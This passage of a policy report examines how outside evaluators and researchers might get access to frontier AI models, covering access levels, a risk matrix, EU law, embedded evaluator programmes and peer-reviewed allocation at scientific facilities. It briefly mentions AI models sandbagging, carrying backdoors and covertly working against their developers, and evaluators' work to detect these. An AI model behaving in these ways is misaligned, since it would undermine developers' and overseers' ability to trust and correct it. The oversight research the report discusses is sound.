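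AL2 would help evaluators study answers that the model rarely gives. If an evaluator knows the first words of such an answer, the probabilities show how likely the model is to use them, so nobody has to wait for the answer to appear. Retraining the model on new data can also bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. However, this access increases the developer's risk. The probabilities can reveal design details such as the model's size, and an evaluator's record of successful attacks could help criminals if it leaked.

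AL3 probably gives the most accurate results. Evaluators could use gradients to search for attacks and examine activations for signs that a model is "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test. They might also find a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, which black-box testing can easily miss even when the evaluator has all the documents. But this much access could help someone reverse-engineer the model, or even recover its weights. Charnock and colleagues say that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence that these methods work comes from open models.

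Evaluators may also have too little time. Apollo Research, an evaluation group that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and the UK's AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That is enough to run existing tests but not to design new ones or repeat those that failed. A longer period might delay a release, and the developer might change the model so much during it that the results no longer apply. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already provide AL2 without much danger. This seems reasonable for retraining through a controlled interface, but they relied on public information about what companies allow, which may be out of date or incomplete.

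### The Access–Risk Matrix

Developers have mostly objected to deeper access on security grounds. RUSI, the British think tank, set up a taskforce to work out which dangers each kind of access creates. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from AI companies. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025, revised its table of risks between workshops, and had experts review drafts in early 2026. Google, one of the companies that grants access, helped fund the project.

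The resulting Access–Risk Matrix covers closed models only. Its rows are eight kinds of access:

- sending queries
- reading the model's internals
- changing the model's internals
- its configuration, such as the system prompt
- training data
- evaluation data and results
- connected tools
- the computers that run the model

The table's columns are model theft, copying the method behind a model, tampering, bypassing safeguards, use as a weapon, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. A rating is high if an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, medium if the access helps but isn't the main route, and low if it contributes only indirectly.

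In the table, the risk of model theft is rated high when evaluators can read a model's internals. An evaluator might want to read a model's activations, for example, to find out whether it is sandbagging. The taskforce worries that someone with this access could copy the weights or learn enough about the architecture to imitate it. Hurel and colleagues list three sorts of safeguard against theft. First, the developer would block exports and run the analysis in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even its operator can't easily inspect. Second, the developer and the evaluator would together screen staff, record and review each session, and limit access to what the test requires. Third, their contract would protect the developer's intellectual property and require the evaluator to destroy its data afterwards.

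These safeguards would stop most evaluators from stealing the weights while still letting them run the test. But the row is too broad, because it covers reading both activations and weights. Someone with the activations from a few thousand requests would still have to reverse-engineer the model, whereas the weights are the whole model. A developer that applied the high rating to the whole row could refuse a fairly safe request for activations by citing the much greater danger of giving access to weights.

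Permission to change a model's internals has the highest risk ratings overall, since an attacker could remove safeguards or insert a backdoor. Even query access has a medium rating for theft, because someone could train a copycat model on the answers. Paying customers can do that too, so the risk of theft is a weak reason to refuse evaluators query access.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. They are based on expert opinion and published research, not on a count of what evaluators have done, and most of the incidents cited did not involve outside evaluators or researchers. One that did was Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023, in which approved researchers received copies of the model and somebody put the full weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Such a leak is much less likely when the model stays on the developer's servers.

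### Research interfaces

Researchers can study a model's internals without receiving a copy of the model by using a research interface, which runs their analysis on the developer's servers and returns the results. The developer chooses which internal values the interface exposes. Bloomfield and colleagues propose trusted research environments that would give scientists similar access to virus data.

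The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American project, already works like this for open-weight models. Researchers use it to inspect and alter the internals of models too big for their own computers. Extending the method to closed models is harder because the developer has to protect its secrets from the researcher, who may not want the developer to see the test. Secure enclaves could protect both, but Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still need everyone to be online at once, and that related tools are inefficient for very large computations.

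An interface would be especially useful to academics who have no relationship with the developer, because adding another approved user would take little work, whereas a visit by an evaluator takes up staff time. Researchers would also need the developer to keep old models running. If a company retires a model six months after someone publishes a worrying result, nobody else can repeat the experiment.

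### What European law can compel

A developer can refuse access under all these arrangements. But the European Commission can overrule a refusal under the AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models on the European market wherever their developers are based.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documents a provider must keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether the provider is following the law. The Commission must state the purpose of its request and set a deadline. A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to make such a request on its behalf.

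Article 92 also lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself, either to judge compliance when the documents aren't enough or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A warning from the scientific panel can prompt an evaluation. The Commission can require access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. Those experts must be independent of every AI provider. A company that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can enforce these rules from August 2026.

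The Commission therefore chooses the examiner, which removes the main conflict of interest. But these powers belong to a regulator that has limited staff and needs a reason to use them. A university group with a good idea for a test can't invoke Article 92 and could only try to interest the Commission or the panel in it.

Routine testing comes under the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they will meet the Act's requirements. Meta refused to sign when the Code came out in 2025. Signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests but doesn't define appropriate access. A signatory can meet the standard with "best practice", with "the state of the art" or with something more innovative. Confusingly, "best practice" here means what companies commonly do and is the lowest of the three.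 Charnock and colleagues match the three to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but that is their own interpretation, and a company could argue for a narrower one.

The Code is more specific about models already on the market. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to publish the criteria they use to judge applications. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test and publish responsibly. This comes close to impartial access, although the developer still applies the criteria and may decide that a very small number of evaluators is adequate.

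### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from the largest online services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator, rather than the company, decides which researchers qualify. Ireland's coordinator handles many of the applications because Meta, TikTok, Google and X have their European headquarters there.

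To become a "vetted researcher", an applicant has to meet these conditions:

- They belong to a research organisation, such as a university.
- They are independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the research.
- They can keep the data secure and protect personal information.
- The data they want, and the time they want it for, are necessary and proportionate.
- The project studies systemic risks in the European Union, or how well the platform deals with them.
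- They will publish the results free of charge.

Suppose a psychologist in Utrecht wants to know whether TikTok recommends videos about self-harm to teenagers who have watched one. She applies through an online portal, either directly to the Irish coordinator or through the Dutch one, which gives an initial opinion. The Irish coordinator has 80 working days to approve her application or explain why it won't. If it approves the application, it sends TikTok a formal request for the data.

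TikTok then has 15 days to ask for changes, only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. It also has to suggest another way to meet the need, such as letting her analyse the data on its own computers. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide. TikTok can't veto the request by citing trade secrets, and it can't turn her down because she criticised it last year.

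The criteria do not include nationality or wealth. But the research organisation requirement excludes independent researchers and most journalists, even skilled ones, and a small institute may struggle to pay for secure storage. The coordinator can end access if a researcher stops meeting the conditions, but must hear the researcher's side first. Rejected applicants receive reasons from a public authority and can challenge its decisions in court.

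The procedure is slow. Researchers could first apply for non-public data on 29 October 2025, and the earliest decisions weren't due until late February 2026. The early results mainly concern a separate part of Article 40, which covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts and view counts. Researchers apply directly to the company for this data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made applying burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. So the companies hindered access when they handled applications themselves, even though the law required them to cooperate.

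Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act would need changes before it could cover frontier models. Leaked TikTok data could badly harm people's privacy, but leaked material from a frontier model could help someone attack a power grid. A coordinator for AI would therefore have to check an applicant's security and intentions much more thoroughly. It would also need staff who understood the difference between asking for a model's activations and asking for its weights.

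### The September pledges

American developers have offered to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for weeks or months. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed the idea in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon followed. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman promised them "employee-like access".

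An embedded evaluator could learn things that querying the model would not reveal, such as whether managers ignored a worry that engineers had raised. The three access levels leave this out because they cover the model and its documents, not the people who built it. The Hugging Face investigation showed how much being on site can matter. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but after noticing gaps in the data they spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

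In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter by evaluators that sets out minimum conditions for this kind of work. They want evaluators to control their own findings, get broad access and have protection from retaliation. They also object to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the company they assess, as Accenture clearly does. Anthropic has also been discussing pilots with non-profit groups that would use their own money.

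Despite the promise of free publication, Reuters' sources said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

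Anthropic's rule for new evaluators is understandable, since a firm that doesn't know how a model works can easily misread a test. But a new evaluator has to win Anthropic's confidence before it can publish a report that Anthropic dislikes, so its independence depends on its relationship with the company. Anthropic could require corrections of factual errors without requiring its approval to publish.

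Employees' freedom to talk is also in dispute. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI denied it. Outsiders can't judge who is right, but one of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators learn little from frightened staff in either case.

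### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
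- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- Goodfire will help to analyse and debug models during training.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. Goodfire is therefore closer to a technical supplier than to an independent examiner.

Depending on the project, the assessors can get versions of models saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring records, some of which goes beyond AL2. Their access to people is much narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to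 bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, and that in many cases it approves the individual members of the research teams. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October, which called for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the limits it describes come from the companies' own announcements.)

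OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects these relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and setting cooling-off periods. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives a fair verdict in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcoming OpenAI's credible choice of partners and the fact that it acted voluntarily, but concluding that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, whose terms fall well short of employee-like access.

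Limited access can still produce important findings. In November, METR published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development. According to NPR, the report led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

### Secrets and the choice of examiner

Developers have some reason to worry that outside evaluators will leak their secrets. An evaluator who learns how OpenAI trains its models and starts work at Anthropic a month later could pass on valuable knowledge without meaning to. But thousands of employees also know how their companies train models, and they change jobs too. American prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing the company's AI secrets. Half a dozen vetted evaluators, working on the developer's premises with their sessions logged, add only a little to the risk of a leak.

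Some of the proposed remedies would do more harm than the leaks. Reuters reported that companies had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, and having staff observe them as they work. The bar would be sensible for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would divide a very small field among the companies. METR, for example, couldn't have examined both OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models. Having an observer present would discourage employees from being frank, and logging which files the evaluator opened would protect most secrets just as well.

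Redaction is harder to settle, because a detail about training can be both a trade secret and the reason a model is dangerous. A developer with the final say will be tempted to cut embarrassing material along with trade secrets, while a careless evaluator with the final say could publish something that helps a competitor. One possible solution is to follow Article 40, under which the company can object and somebody else rules on the objection. A neutral reviewer could read the disputed passage in confidence and decide whether to publish it, summarise it or show it only to a regulator.

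Most of the evidence for not letting companies choose their own examiners comes from other industries. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment that Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew their measurements might be rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment shows that ordinary professionals shade their results when the company they inspect is also their client, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, because it changed several things at once.

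Random assignment is difficult in AI evaluation because few people can investigate a training run, and they disagree about how to do it, whereas any competent technician can measure smoke. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers can't yet evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. A randomly chosen firm might be independent and still miss important problems.

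The selection could be independent without being random. An outside body could keep a list of evaluators who had shown they were competent, secure and free of other business with developers, and choose from it to suit each problem. A developer could object to a choice for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest or poor security, but not because the evaluator had been critical. Developers could pay into a common fund, which would also help address who will pay for all this, a question that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised with CNBC. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, would have experts outside the companies judge whether safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill would create a market for independent verification and attract more people to the field.

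A government body could use its choice of evaluators to reward or punish companies, as with the White House's partner lists, so it would have to publish its criteria and reasons. But there are already competent evaluators whom the developers haven't chosen. Researchers can currently ask a regulator for access to TikTok's data, but they can examine OpenAI's training run only if OpenAI chooses them.

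## Scientific facilities that allocate access by peer review

Mathematicians made a similar complaint in the autumn of 2026, but they wanted to use the best AI models rather than examine them. On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, from a model that nobody outside the company could use. On 6 October it published more than 700 further manuscripts, with solutions to 377 hard problems. Physicists have shared scarce machines for decades, and their laboratories choose users by having other scientists read the proposals and recommend the best ones.

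### The dispute among mathematicians

On 29 October, leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London to discuss what AI was doing to their field. More than 300 people came and another 700 joined online, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that relays the Guardian's reporting.

Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, compared AI companies with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, he said, a research board decides on access with advice from scientific committees. He asked why the companies should decide who gets their tools, and by what criteria. The British newspaper The Observer first published his remarks, and Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026) reported them in Spanish.

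Bridson accepts that some secrets are legitimate, such as a technique for breaking the encryption that protects online commerce. He objects to private companies owning fundamental knowledge, and fears that people will one day be unable to understand research without paying for a chatbot. Fields medalist Martin Hairer told the paper that open models are no substitute because they can't compete with the best closed ones. Coda Story reports a related fear that companies will restrict access to a select few or charge too much for it.

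The companies also influence who explains the results. The mathematician Terence Tao said that Anthropic pays mathematicians to write up problems its models have solved, and so chooses the writers. OpenAI says its model has proved part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Some caution is reasonable. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the computer-checked version of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the accompanying paper. But outsiders discovered the mismatch because they could read both versions, which they can't do with the Yang–Mills proof.

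According to Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026), OpenAI says it consulted an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about how to release the October results. The institute said, however, that it didn't endorse testing the hardest problems with proprietary models that the rest of the field can't use. Unlike CERN's research board, advisers of this kind can't refuse anything.

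Wider access wouldn't settle every grievance. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians had never asked for this work and accused OpenAI of plagiarism over Navier–Stokes. Two mathematicians say they were close to a similar result, but OpenAI denies having seen their work, according to Antena 3's *OpenAI donează 5 milioane de dolari matematicienilor, după acuzații de plagiat*. The Royal Society meeting produced no joint statement and no date for talks with the companies.

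### What the Simons fund offers

Two weeks before the meeting, on 15 October, the Simons Foundation (2026), an American funder of mathematics and basic science, had announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians cope with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic committed $5 million each, which leaves $5 million for the foundation. Anthropic's $5 million is partly computing and use of Claude. OpenAI promised model access and computing on top of its $5 million, judging by the company posts in NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026).

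The Simons Foundation selects the recipients, partly through an open call for proposals. The grants pay for workshops, conferences, lectures and special programmes where mathematicians can assess AI-assisted results, learn to use the tools and agree on standards. Researchers the foundation supports in mathematics and other basic sciences also get AI tools and computing. The fund is therefore mainly for understanding what AI has already produced, and access to the models is a secondary benefit for grant holders.

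Having a foundation choose who gets access is better than having OpenAI choose, but the companies still control what they supply. OpenAI promised "access to our models", which doesn't commit it to including the unreleased one. Anthropic called the foundation's approach "community-driven", which could mean anything from a panel of mathematicians to a few phone calls.

In the Simons Foundation's existing programme, *Targeted Grants to Institutes*, the foundation's scientific staff, its advisory board and an external committee of experts all review full proposals, and its own employees can't receive money from the grants. If the foundation distributes the companies' money with the same kind of review, mathematicians will have much of the say that Bridson wants for them, at least over the grants. On 19 October the foundation also opened a call for institutes that combine mathematics and AI, with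 a deadline of 1 December (Simons Foundation's *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026)). Six weeks is a short time to write a proposal and suits institutes that already have staff for it.

Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London who was born in Romania, raised a more serious problem. She told The Observer that institutions in most countries, including Romania, can't apply to use the models. If she is right, the programme isn't impartial, however good its reviewers are. It excludes institutions because of their country, even though a theorem about prime numbers is no more dangerous in one country than in another.

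### A proposal at CERN

Most physicists who use the LHC work at a university or institute that has joined one of the big collaborations, such as ATLAS, and share its data with thousands of colleagues. They don't apply for access in the way Bridson's comparison might suggest. CERN's committees have a more direct role in choosing smaller experiments that need a particular beam or hall.

SHiP, a planned experiment at CERN, shows how peer review of access works. Its team wants to fire protons into a dense target and look for unknown particles that hardly interact with ordinary matter. In October 2013, the team sent a short expression of interest to the committee that reviews experiments at two of CERN's older accelerators. The committee, made up mainly of scientists from outside CERN, appoints referees who question each team about its physics, costs and equipment. The SHiP team submitted a full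 technical proposal in 2015, and the committee recommended a more detailed design study.

The original design needed an expensive new underground hall, so the team redesigned the experiment to fit an existing one. But a rival project called HIKE would have used the same hall to study rare decays of particles called kaons. The committee reviewed the competing proposals, and in March 2024 CERN's Research Board, which the director-general chairs, chose SHiP. The process had taken more than ten years.

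The committee gives scientific advice, but the board makes the decision because it also has to consider CERN's budget and other plans. A losing team at least knows which project won and has discussed its own at length with the referees. It can revise its proposal or take it to another laboratory, but that is little comfort after years of work. CERN's safety staff review experiments separately, because an experiment can be scientifically sound and still be dangerous.

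CERN's member states pay for the accelerators, roughly in proportion to national income. The institutes in a collaboration generally pay for their own detectors and travel, so a university in a poor country may be unable to afford to join even if it is welcome. Politics can also limit access. When CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024, about 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost access, but Russians who worked for institutes elsewhere could stay. Excluding scientists by institute was fairer than banning Russian citizens, but the decision still didn't depend on whether any particular scientist was a risk.

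### A proposal at an American X-ray source

The US Department of Energy runs 28 scientific user facilities, including X-ray sources, supercomputers and nanotechnology laboratories. Under the department's definition, they are open to all potential users regardless of nationality or institution, and they allocate time by reviewing the merit of the proposed work. This is closer to impartial access than what most AI programmes promise.

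Suppose a biochemist at a small college in Ohio wants to use the Advanced Photon Source, a machine near Chicago that produces very bright X-rays, to find the structure of a protein. Her college signs an agreement with the laboratory, and she submits a proposal that explains the science, the instrument she needs and the time it will take. Outside scientists score the proposal, and the facility assigns time on each instrument mainly by score. A proposal can stay active for several rounds, so if she narrowly misses out, she can compete again without submitting a new one.

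Laboratory staff review safety separately from scientific merit. Before the experiment, the researcher lists everyone who will take part, the materials they will bring and the hazards involved. Staff can demand changes, and even the highest-scoring experiment can't start without their approval. Foreign visitors also need clearance under the department's security rules, which can take longer for people from some countries. Nationality plays no part in the scientific score, but it can delay or prevent a visit.

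The biochemist pays nothing for the X-rays if she intends to publish her results, but a drug company that wants to keep its results secret has to pay the full cost of its time. The public subsidises research that everyone can read, and companies can still use the machine without a subsidy. The biochemist's college may have to pay for her flight, although at some instruments she could post her samples and let the staff run the experiment.

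An AI company could adopt most of this for mathematics. Mathematicians would submit problems, a panel would choose among them, and those selected would use the model free if they agreed to publish their results. A hedge fund that wanted to keep its results private could pay. The company would still control security and could reserve some capacity for its own research, but its executives wouldn't choose which mathematicians got the rest.

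### Public computing for AI

Governments have used this method to share computers. The best-known American attempt is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and technology companies. In June, the Leiden Declaration on mathematics and AI called on governments to invest in public alternatives to commercial technology, so that power isn't concentrated in private hands (Universiteit Leiden (2026)).

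NAIRR offers computing time, data, software and models to researchers and teachers based in the United States. Applicants describe the project and the resources it needs, and reviewers assess whether the project is sound and suits the machines. The first round, in May 2024, supported 35 projects, 27 on computers that NSF funds and 8 on Department of Energy systems. In 2025 NSF said the pilot had connected more than 400 research teams with resources. That figure doesn't show how many sound proposals received no resources.

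The NAIRR pilot is a small version of the plan a federal task force recommended in 2023, which called for spending $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot has depended heavily on existing machines and on donations from companies. Donated computing can help many students, but a company can decide not to renew its donation.

Access to NAIRR sometimes comes with other grants. In October 2026 NSF offered supplements of up to $100,000 for work on a school AI competition, and recipients will also get access to NAIRR. Only researchers who already hold certain NSF awards can apply, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Offers Up to $100K in Funding for Presidential AI Challenge* (2026). This saves paperwork, since NSF has already reviewed them, but it favors researchers who already have funding.

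Europe's AI Factories combine supercomputers with technical help. (CEPI uses the same name for its planned regional computing centres.) By October 2025 the European Union had selected 19 AI Factories in 16 countries. Companies can apply for up to 5,000 hours of graphics processor time through a quick "playground" route, up to 50,000 hours through a "fast lane", or more through a fuller scientific and technical review. Small firms and start-ups pay nothing for eligible work, and academic researchers apply through separate calls.

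The small awards use little computing time. JUPITER, a German supercomputer linked to one of the factories, has about 24,000 graphics processors, so an award of 5,000 processor-hours equals about 12 minutes on the whole machine, or 26 days on eight processors. Checking a beginner's proposal as carefully as a request for a month of JUPITER would waste applicants' and reviewers' time.

Romania is one of the countries with an AI Factory, so a mathematician in Bucharest could get processors more easily than the models she needs. She could run an open model on them, but that wouldn't satisfy Hairer, and public computing wouldn't give her OpenAI's weights.

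Some shared computers are open only to members, such as those run by Empire AI, a group of public and private research institutions in New York State. Simons Foundation's *Funding Opportunity Available for Empire AI Projects* (2026) announces $6 million for two-year research programmes on these machines. The Transmitter's *Utilizing the Full Power of Empire AI Request for Applications* explains that applicants must hold a tenured or tenure-track post at a member institution. A postdoctoral researcher at Columbia therefore can't lead an application, and neither can a professor at a college outside the group. The foundation has also paid $75 million so that its own research institute and the City University of New York can take part. Its support for the university is a good example of equitable access, because a large public university might otherwise have had to stay out.

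### Whether reviewers favour insiders

Peer review is impartial only if reviewers judge the proposal rather than the person who wrote it, and there is good evidence that they often don't. In 1997 Wennerås and Wold examined fellowship applications to the Swedish Medical Research Council. Applicants with ties to a committee member received higher scores than equally productive applicants without such ties, even though that member couldn't score their applications. Excusing reviewers with conflicts of interest evidently wasn't enough to prevent favoritism. Women also had to be much more productive than men to get the same score.

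In a better-controlled experiment, reported in 2022, Huber and colleagues sent hundreds of reviewers a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known colleague, and varied the name shown on it. Of the reviewers who saw only Inoua's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 23% of those who saw only Smith's and 48% of those who saw no name. Smith's record isn't evidence that the same journal article is better, but experience matters more in a proposal for machine time because it is some evidence that the applicant can finish the project.

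Small advantages can also grow. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt compared young Dutch researchers who had scored just above and just below the cut-off for a grant. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much funding as the losers, partly because the losers applied less often. Access to a powerful AI model could have a similar effect, since mathematicians who get it first will have more results to cite in their next application.

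Reviewers also notice quality. Li and Agha studied more than 130,000 grants from the National Institutes of Health and found that better-scored projects produced more publications, citations and patents, after allowing for the applicants' records. But reviewers are less reliable at ranking good proposals. In a 2018 experiment by Pier and colleagues, 43 reviewers assessed 25 strong applications and hardly agreed at all about which were better. These studies suggest that reviewers can usually separate sound proposals from bad ones but should be much less confident about the order of closely ranked proposals.

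### Hidden names, reserved shares and lotteries

In 2018 the managers of the Hubble Space Telescope adopted one of the simplest remedies for bias, which was to hide applicants' names from reviewers. Men had done better than women in earlier rounds, but after that the gap mostly disappeared. More people who had never led a Hubble project also won telescope time. Reviewers check a team's expertise only after ranking the science, and they can reject a team that clearly can't do the work.

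Another remedy is to reserve a share of access. INCITE, which allocates time on the Department of Energy's largest supercomputers, set aside 10% for researchers early in their careers. Chile gets about 10% of the observing time on many of the foreign telescopes it hosts, for which Chilean astronomers compete among themselves. This share has helped build up astronomy in Chile, but it departs from impartial access because a weaker local proposal can beat a stronger foreign one. That may be fair, since Chile provides the sites in the Atacama desert. A reserved share for newcomers or poorly funded institutions is easier to defend because it corrects a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of the work.

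Small starter grants help people with no results yet to build a record, provided that the next stage has room for those who succeed. ACCESS, an NSF programme for sharing supercomputers, requires little more than a short description for its smallest allocation and reserves panel review for its largest. The AI for Math Fund made 29 awards from 280 submissions in its first round (EIN Presswire's *AI For Math Fund Awards Human Computation Institute $804,540*), a success rate of about 10%, with grants of up to $1 million. It also offers seed grants of up to $100,000, which it reviews on a rolling basis (Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*).

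Lotteries are a more radical option. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using one in 2013 for its Explorer Grants. Reviewers decide whether each proposal is suitable, and the council draws the winners at random from those that pass. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when it can't decide between proposals near the cut-off. In a survey of applicants to the New Zealand council, 63% accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants, but only 40% accepted one for other kinds of grant.

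Suppose 60 sound proposals compete for 10 places. In a lottery, each has a one in six chance, and someone who enters three such rounds has a 42% chance of winning at least once. If reviewers instead rank the proposals and always slightly prefer famous universities, an applicant from an obscure one could narrowly lose all three rounds. Applicants who lose a lottery also learn that their proposals were good enough. A lottery doesn't help people whom reviewers wrongly exclude before the draw, so the entry test has to be short and open to appeal.

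If one proposal in the 60 is exceptional, a lottery will probably reject it. Reviewers could avoid most of this loss by giving three places to proposals they agree are outstanding and drawing the other seven by lot from the rest.

### When the scarce thing is dangerous

These rules would need several changes before they could govern access to a dangerous AI capability. At CERN, reviewers assess whether an experiment is worth doing and safety staff assess whether it could hurt somebody at the laboratory, but neither group checks whether the applicant will use the results to cause harm, such as by attacking a power grid. A malicious applicant could write an excellent proposal, so vetting would have to come first, and anyone who failed it would have to be refused, even if they had a strong proposal, qualified for a reserved share or won a lottery.

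The scientists who review proposals could still rank them without knowing who the applicants were, provided a separate team did the vetting. The vetting team would need to know the applicants' identities, but a prestigious employer would then help an applicant only where it was evidence of good security.

The number of places would also need a different justification. An X-ray instrument can't serve two teams at once, whereas a company can add users to a model until it runs out of processors. If the company admits only 50 organisations because each new one adds some risk, that is a safety limit, and it should explain how it chose 50. A draw could still fill the places fairly, but if the applicants are hospitals that need to find flaws in their systems, the company should consider urgency before drawing lots.

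The rule about publishing needs the most care. Free access in return for publication works well for research on proteins or prime numbers, but publishing a working attack on a hospital system before anyone has repaired the flaw would be reckless. Users could follow the usual convention for software flaws and publish after the repair. Paid access is also risky because it lets customers keep their results secret. A drug company can reasonably hide results from competitors, but no user of a dangerous capability should be able to pay to hide its work from the people who monitor misuse.

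Scientific review is also slow. SHiP's ten years don't indicate how long an AI programme would take, but applicants can wait months even at a facility that allocates time three times a year. In that time, a defender could lose most of its head start over attackers. Advance vetting and reserved emergency capacity would help here as much as on CEPI's platform.

Mathematicians need fewer of these controls than hospitals or virologists do, because few theorems are dangerous. But a model that can prove theorems may also be good at hacking, and a company can't easily give someone one ability without the other. The company could instead work like the X-ray source that takes samples by post. A mathematician would submit a problem, the company's staff would run the model on it, and she would get back the proof without using the model herself. The staff would refuse requests like the one Bridson worries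 about, for a way to break the encryption on everyone's bank account. Much mathematics is done by trying an idea, seeing it fail and trying another within the hour. She couldn't use the model that way under this arrangement, so it would suit unreleased models better than those already on sale.

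## Consortia of developers under public rules

A public laboratory can divide time on its machine fairly because it doesn't compete with the scientists who apply. The best AI models belong to competing companies, several of which now want to act together on safety. A group of rivals that shares warnings could protect the public, but it could also keep out newcomers. American courts have dealt with groups of competitors for more than a century and have sometimes let them continue only if they admitted outsiders on fair terms.

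### Why developers want to cooperate

A trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, so a company that finds such a trick can help its rivals by telling them. Developers can also warn each other about criminals who move to another chatbot after losing an account, and about distillation, the copying of a model's skills by training a cheaper model on its answers.

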